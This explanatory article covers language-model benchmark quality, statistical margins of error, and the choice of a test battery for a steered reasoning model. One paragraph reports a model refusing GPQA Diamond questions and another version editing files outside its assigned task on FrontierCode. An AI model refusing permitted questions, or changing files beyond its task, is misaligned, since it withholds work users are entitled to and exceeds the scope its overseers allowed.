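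Relabelling doesn't change total scores much either. DeepSeek's largest V4 base model scores 90.8% on MMLU-Redux, only 0.7 points above its MMLU score, and the older V3.2 base model scores 0.3 points lower on MMLU-Redux than on MMLU. Wrong labels matter more when researchers look at the individual answers that changed. If a model scores 94%, bad questions may account for many of its remaining errors, so a change from "wrong" to "right" may not be an improvement.

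TruthfulQA has a different weakness in that the wording of its options can give the answer away. The true options often deny or qualify something, while the false ones tend to make a bold claim. A model that merely favoured cautious wording could beat chance without using the question, and steering a model towards caution could raise its score. Researchers can test for this by scoring the same options with the question removed. If the intervention changes that score about as much as it changes the ordinary one, it has probably changed the model's preference for certain wording rather than its knowledge.

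Newer benchmarks have faults too. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a theoretical physics benchmark. It also dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests.

### What newer benchmarks add

MMLU-Pro is the most direct replacement for MMLU. It is harder and has up to ten options per question, so guessing earns about 10% and a damaged model's score can drop further. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists scores for three DeepSeek base models, from V3.2 to the largest V4, which range from 87.8% to 90.1% on MMLU but from 65.5% to 73.5% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU's ceiling explains only part of that difference, since the MMLU-Pro range is also wider in log-odds (0.38 against 0.23).

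GPQA Diamond (science) and AIME (mathematics) require longer reasoning than most of the original battery, so they can detect failures that occur partway through a long chain of thought, which a single prediction on MMLU would miss. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. None of the four original tests covers that skill. In the study by Sun and colleagues, ordinary safety training lowered IFEval scores far more than MMLU scores.

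Agent tasks go further by requiring a model to complete many dependent steps with software tools and to notice and fix its own mistakes. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, includes engineering and scientific problems that the model must solve from a command line.

The price of most of these tests is precision. If 10% of answers flip in a single pair of runs, the 95% margins of error for the change are roughly:

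| Test | Questions or tasks | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 7.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 11 |

Long sampled answers often flip more than 10% of the time, so the last three figures are optimistic. AIME 2025 is also close to its ceiling. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on it in December 2025, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

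Repeating a small test reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't add new problems. Anthropic ran the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science ten times each, and the standard error was still 3.5–4.5 points, about what 120 to 200 independent trials would give, rather than the 700 it ran. This is because a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Pairing the runs by task helps here, since many of these tasks will have the same result before and after the intervention.

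Behaviour also affects scores on newer tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when testers counted refusals as failures, and 93.18% when another model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. On FrontierCode, which grades changes to software, Claude Fable 5.1 passed more of the correctness checks when it was set to work harder, but its overall score fell because it also edited files outside the task. Steering a model towards thoroughness could plausibly cause a similar drop.

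### A battery for a steered reasoning model

Researchers who steer Qwen3.6 27B towards a formal tone and want to know what else has changed could start with the nine benchmarks NVIDIA used to check a version of this model compressed to 4 bits. These include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, an agent task and a test of instruction following (IFBench), but none of the original four. NVIDIA's 8-bit baseline scored 86.0% on GPQA Diamond, while Qwen reports 87.8% for the model, so the researchers need to run their own baseline.

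A reasonable choice would be the five tests below. The last column gives the smallest budget each can support if the steering does no net harm, assuming that 10% of answers flip on the first three and 20% on the other two, with one attempt per question:

| Test | Reason to include it | Smallest budget, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, answering with a letter and no written reasoning | Measures knowledge without long answers, and gives a lower baseline with more room to fall | 0.7 |
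| GSM8K, plus new problems of the same kind | Detects broken written solutions cheaply, and separates memory from reasoning | 2.2 |
| IFEval | Detects a loss of control over format and length, which a change of tone could cause | 3.4 |
| About 300 ArXivMath problems, all newer than the model | Requires long reasoning on questions that can't be in the training data | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | Requires many dependent steps, with a baseline of 59.3% that leaves room to fall | 12 |

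The June 2026 release of ArXivMath had 49 problems, so six monthly releases of that size would supply about 300. The researchers should try a small sample first, because the problems may be too hard. If the unsteered model solves only 5% of them, even a large loss of ability would barely lower its score, and easier competition problems would work better.

Several attempts per problem would make the last two tests more precise, but the tests would probably still detect only large losses. Making four attempts at each of the 300 problems, with and without steering, requires generating 2,400 long solutions. The researchers should decide on the tests and budgets before seeing any results, as CAISI did with its choice of benchmarks.

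AIME 2025 is left out because it has only 30 problems and NVIDIA's baseline already scores 93.1%. GPQA Diamond is larger, but with 198 questions and a baseline near 88%, it would add little to MMLU-Pro and the mathematics problems. MMLU-Pro also has harder science questions than ARC-Challenge. TruthfulQA scores would be hard to interpret for this vector because a formal tone may itself favour cautiously worded options.
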